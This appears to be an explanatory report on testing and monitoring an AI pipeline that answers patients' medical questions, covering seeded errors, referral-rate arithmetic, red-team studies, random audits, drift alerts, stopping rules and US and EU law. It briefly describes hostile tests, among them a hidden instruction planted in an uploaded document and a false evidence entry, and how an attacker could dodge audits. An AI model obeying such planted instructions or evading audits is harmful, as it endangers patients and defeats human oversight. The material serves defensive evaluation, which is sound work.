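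To test the validator, clinicians take correct answers and plant one error in each. In an answer about apixaban, a slight error might be wrong advice about food, a moderate one a dose just above the limit, and a severe one the claim that ibuprofen is safe. To test for omissions, they delete the warning about signs of bleeding that need urgent help. The results need to be reported separately for each level of severity. A validator that catches 95% of slight errors, 90% of moderate ones and 55% of severe ones averages 80%, the same as the invented service's figure, but misses nearly half of the errors that could kill someone. None of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed tested whether a judge's scores reflect severity.

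Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, so the validator should also be run on the errors the generator made in the first test. At the invented service's error rate, clinicians would have to grade 2,500 answers to find 100 natural errors, which would cost $20,000 even at four minutes per answer.

MedJUDGE adds three consistency tests. A judge fails if its scores vary by 5% or more when the same material appears in a different order or is scored on a different scale. It also fails if its scores have a correlation of 0.2 or more with answer length. Nobody has validated these limits on clinical tasks, and Li and colleagues present them only as starting points.

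Testing the reviewers means slipping answers with known errors into the review queue. A program has to intercept these seeded answers afterwards so that none reaches a patient. The seeded errors should be about as common as real ones, since reviewers who meet an unusual number of mistakes will look harder than usual. They should also appear throughout the shift, to reveal any effect of fatigue. If the reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate probably lies between 60% and 78%. That is precise enough for planning, but if twelve reviewers share the 100 errors, each sees only about eight, which is far too few to judge any one reviewer.

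### Why a referral rate is not a safety measure

A service that sends 40% of its cases to clinicians may sound cautious. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show why that figure alone is no evidence of safety. They ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Under the test's rules, verdicts below a threshold would go to a clinician. The share of cases that end with the right verdict is then

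$$R = ca + (1-c)h$$

Here $c$ is coverage, $a$ is the accuracy of the verdicts released without review, and $h$ is the share of referred cases that are correct after review. The referral rate is $1-c$, so it doesn't measure $a$ or $h$.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, froze it, and tested it on the other half. A system passed if they could be 95% confident that at least 76% of its final verdicts were right. Six of the 16 results show how little the referral rate predicts:

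| System | Cases referred | Right after review | Lower confidence limit | Lowest $h$ at which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None (fails) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

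GPT-5.6-Luna referred about twice as many cases as GPT-5.5 and still had more wrong verdicts. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, so the only workable threshold was one that referred every case. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review (72.5% and 72.8%), but Sonnet 5 needed fewer referrals because its confidence values better distinguished its mistakes from its correct answers.

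No clinician reviewed the referred cases, so the "right after review" column relies on an assumed value of $h$, which Chatrath and colleagues set at 90% for every system. By a rough calculation from their figures, Sonnet 5 got about half of its referred cases wrong, so clinicians would have to correct around four in five of those errors without making any correct answers wrong. Some of the catch rates measured in other studies are far lower. The last column is therefore the most useful for a hospital, which can compare it with the results of its own seeded-error test. GPT-5.6-Luna would fail if $h$ were even slightly below 90%.

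The study also shows the danger of judging a threshold on the same cases used to choose it. Chatrath and colleagues required each threshold to beat the target by five percentage points on the first half of the cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen this way met the target on the second half, compared with 46% of those chosen without the margin. A builder whose threshold fails should collect new cases before trying again, since adjusting it to fit the second half would repeat the problem.

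These results come from audits of past records. The formula counts every mistake equally, but a target of 76% would be far too low for advice about blood thinners. The method allows an extra limit on severe failures, which the comparison above doesn't use.

### Harmful answers per thousand, with delay beside it

In the invented service, 176 of the day's 10,000 answers (17.6 per thousand) still contain an error that matters when they reach patients. This rate is the best final measure because it includes how the parts of the pipeline affect each other. A new validator could do better in its own test and still increase the number of harmful answers reaching patients, if its extra false alarms made reviewers hurry.

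Delay should be reported alongside the rate of harmful answers, because a service can lower that rate by not answering. Suppose the invented service sent every answer to its twelve reviewers and released only the answers they had checked. They would finish 1,440 answers a day, and about 17 of those would still be harmful. That is 1.7 per thousand questions asked, a tenth of the earlier rate, but 8,560 people would get no answer that day. Delay figures should include the slowest cases as well as the average, and show urgent questions separately.

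Precise results need large tests. If a service's true rate is 17.6 per 1,000 questions, a test of 1,000 questions could easily give a rate between 9 and 26 per 1,000. With 5,000 questions, the range narrows to about 14 to 21 per 1,000.

The team runs the hostile tests on a copy of the service that has no real patients. It repeats the questions with a hidden instruction in an uploaded document, then with a false entry in the evidence source, then with a flood of extra flags, and finally with the validator switched off. The team should report each condition's result separately, because an average would depend mostly on how many attacks the testers happened to include.

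The last step before launch is a silent run, in which the pipeline processes live questions but nobody acts on its answers. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a handbook chapter on AI governance, recommends using this period to measure how many alerts and false positives the system produces, and notes that the results sometimes differ substantially from earlier tests. A silent run can also show whether the planned number of reviewers is enough, before any patient has to wait for them.

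### What medical red-team studies cover

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on robustness, privacy, bias and hallucination. The robustness test used only exam questions that a model had answered correctly. A program then altered each question for up to five rounds, using six kinds of change, such as adding irrelevant details or a physically impossible test result. The models changed 94% of their correct answers to wrong ones. On open-ended health questions, the six best models failed in more than 70% of cases.

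Ordinary patients would not see a 94% error rate, because the program could try several times and needed to succeed only once. Its most effective change was to reverse the question, for instance by asking which treatment is *not* the best, which patients seldom do. Newer models have also since replaced those tested, which include o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The result is still good evidence that a high exam score doesn't make a model hard to mislead.

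A broader study comes from John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested 11 models on 690 scenarios covering clinical accuracy, privacy, fairness, ethics and other subjects. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored 0 on at least one scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, averaged 0.887 but never scored below 0.53. Feier and colleagues conclude that the worst result matters more than the average. An average can hide a dangerous failure, but a minimum depends on a single answer and tends to fall as testers add scenarios. The number of severe failures per thousand scenarios would be a steadier measure.

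GPT-5 scored the answers first, although it was also one of the models being tested. Clinicians then checked 10% of the answers, including all the high-risk ones, and found that GPT-5 tended to give too much credit to kindly worded answers that left out a necessary safety step. Most of their corrections were on topics such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. A team that uses a model to score its own red-team test should therefore have clinicians read every answer on the most dangerous topics.

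Both studies tested models alone, without a validator, review threshold or queue. The studies can help a builder choose a generator and collect test questions, but they can't show how many bad answers a pipeline would release.

### The arithmetic of random audits

Once the service is open, nobody knows which released answers are wrong, but a random audit can find some of them. Suppose an attacker alters 20 of the service's passed answers every day. The chance that the audit catches at least one is

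$$P = 1-(1-sc)^{nd}$$

where $s$ is the share of answers in the audit, $c$ is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, $n$ is the number of altered answers a day and $d$ is the number of days. With a 2% audit and a 70% catch rate, each altered answer has a 1.4% chance of discovery. The chance of catching at least one is about 25% in a day and 86% in a week.

| Share audited | Reviews a day | Cost a day | Detection in one day | Detection in a week |
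|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87 | $700 | 13% | 63% |
| 2% | 174 | $1,400 | 25% | 86% |
| 5% | 436 | $3,500 | 51% | 99% |

A 2% audit takes 11.6 hours a day, slightly more than the twelve reviewers have to spare, so the service would need to hire more staff.

The calculation assumes that the attack continues at the same rate, that every passed answer is equally likely to be selected, and that the reviewer catches 70% of errors. The 70% figure may be optimistic, because the reviewer has no validator's objection to work from in an audit. If the reviewer catches only 15.8% of errors, as in the study of junior clinicians described earlier, the chance of detecting the attack within a week falls to 36%. An attack on a single patient would almost certainly go undetected. With one altered answer a day, a 2% audit has only a 9% chance of finding any in a week, even if the reviewer catches 70% of errors.

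Staff may also catch an altered answer without recognising an attack. The service already releases 80 faulty answers a day that the validator missed, and the audit should find about eight of those a week. The attack adds two to that weekly count. From the count alone, staff would need about two months to be reasonably sure that errors had increased. They can find out much sooner by checking whether the errors share a drug, a source document or an evidence version.

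The service must choose its audit sample without using the confidence score, because an attacker may have raised it. If all the altered answers were in the more confident half of the passed answers and the service audited only the other half, it would never find any. Auditing 3% of the less confident half and 1% of the more confident half would still cut the chance of detection in a week to 63%, from 86% with the same 174 reviews spread evenly. Clinicians can review extra low-scoring answers as well, but these shouldn't replace the random sample. The choice must also be unpredictable, since an attacker could avoid an audit of every fiftieth answer.

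The same audit measures the validator's performance on natural errors, which planted errors can't measure. If the audit finds 34 errors in 30 days, and each had a 1.4% chance of discovery, the service is releasing about 80 errors a day. Planting errors in the audit sample would test the 70% detection rate used in that estimate.

### Watching for change

A pipeline can get worse even if nobody alters it. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists causes including new kinds of patients, changes in clinical practice and changes in the data from other systems. Li and colleagues note that suppliers also update commercial models often and without notice, and that none of the 49 studies checked whether a judge's performance stayed the same over time.

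The simplest protection is to run a fixed set of test cases every day. MedJUDGE proposes an alert when the results move more than 5% from their baseline. The set should test for the most dangerous errors on every high-risk topic, because a false entry about one drug will not change the answers to questions about others. Clinicians have to update the expected answers when guidelines change, and the cases should stay secret so that nobody can tune the system to pass them.

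Results are easier to interpret when versions are locked, meaning that the service records which generator, validator, instructions, evidence and threshold it is using and tests any change before adopting it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends setting the criteria for an update in advance and keeping the ability to suspend the system or restore the old version. How much to retest depends on the change. Under Chatrath and colleagues' rules, a new cost or reliability target requires only a new calculation. A new definition of a correct answer requires rescoring the saved results, if they contain enough information. A new model, tool or patient population requires rerunning the tests.

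Flag rates give an early warning of flooding attacks and faulty updates. The invented service flags 1,280 answers on a normal day. If only chance changed that number, nearly every day would have between 1,180 and 1,380 flags. An attack that added 160 flags a day would stand out on the first day, and one that added 80 a day would usually show up in the combined total for two or three days. Real services have busy Mondays and flu seasons, so they need wider limits based on their own history.

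Override rates are harder to interpret. MedJUDGE proposes a formal review when people override the judge in more than 15% of cases. The systematic review *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* includes four studies that reported override rates of 12% to 38% for alerts from other kinds of medical AI. Many working systems would therefore exceed that limit. The invented service would exceed it every day, because reviewers release about 82% of flagged answers unchanged. Most flags are false alarms, and reviewers also miss some real errors.

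A change in the share of flagged answers that reviewers release unchanged is more informative than its level. If the share rises from 82% to about 90%, the generator may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking carefully. Seeded errors can show which happened. MedJUDGE also proposes recalibrating the judge about every three months and adding experts to a validation panel until one more changes the measured agreement by less than 0.05. These numbers have not been validated, and neither have its error limits for each risk tier.

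To connect these measurements, the service should log for each answer the draft, the evidence version, the validator's verdict, the score, the threshold, the reviewer's changes and the time of each step. Without the original draft, for example, nobody can tell whether the generator or the reviewer introduced an error.

### A rule for stopping

The service should write its stopping rule before it opens, when nobody is under pressure to keep it running. The rule might include the following:

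- If one released answer could have killed a patient, hold all answers on that topic until staff find the cause.
- If the validator misses a severe test error that it used to catch, stop all automatic release and restore the last version that passed.
- If the audit finds three errors about the same drug in a week, hold all answers about that drug.

Two errors about the same drug in one week are a good reason to investigate but a poor trigger for a hold. The audit normally finds eight errors a week. If each were equally likely to involve any of 200 drugs, at least two would involve the same drug by chance in about one week in eight. Matches would be more frequent in practice because some drugs are much more common than others.

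If the service is stopped, patients would get the prepared messages and clinic numbers that it already uses when its queue is full. Clinicians couldn't review everything instead, because 10,000 reviews a day would take 83 people. The clinician on duty should be able to stop the service without asking a manager, and it should reopen only after the cause is fixed and the test cases pass.

Hospitals may do little of this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians in development, but none described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review, and a study may leave out arrangements that a hospital has, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, likewise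 found no consistent approach to monitoring systems in routine care and little mature evidence from them.

### What the law requires

In the United States, a pipeline may count as a medical device, depending on what its maker intends it to do. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of internet-capable devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance explains how to meet these requirements.

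Separate FDA guidance covers predetermined change control plans, in which a maker and the agency agree in advance on future updates and the tests each must pass. These plans are optional and FDA guidance isn't binding, although Li and colleagues write that this guidance mandates ongoing evaluation. A maker without a plan may need new clearance for a significant update.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment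 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The EU's medical device rules already require makers to monitor their products after sale.

None of these laws sets a maximum number of harmful answers per thousand or a minimum catch rate for reviewers. Regulatory clearance also doesn't mean a product has improved patients' health. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions.
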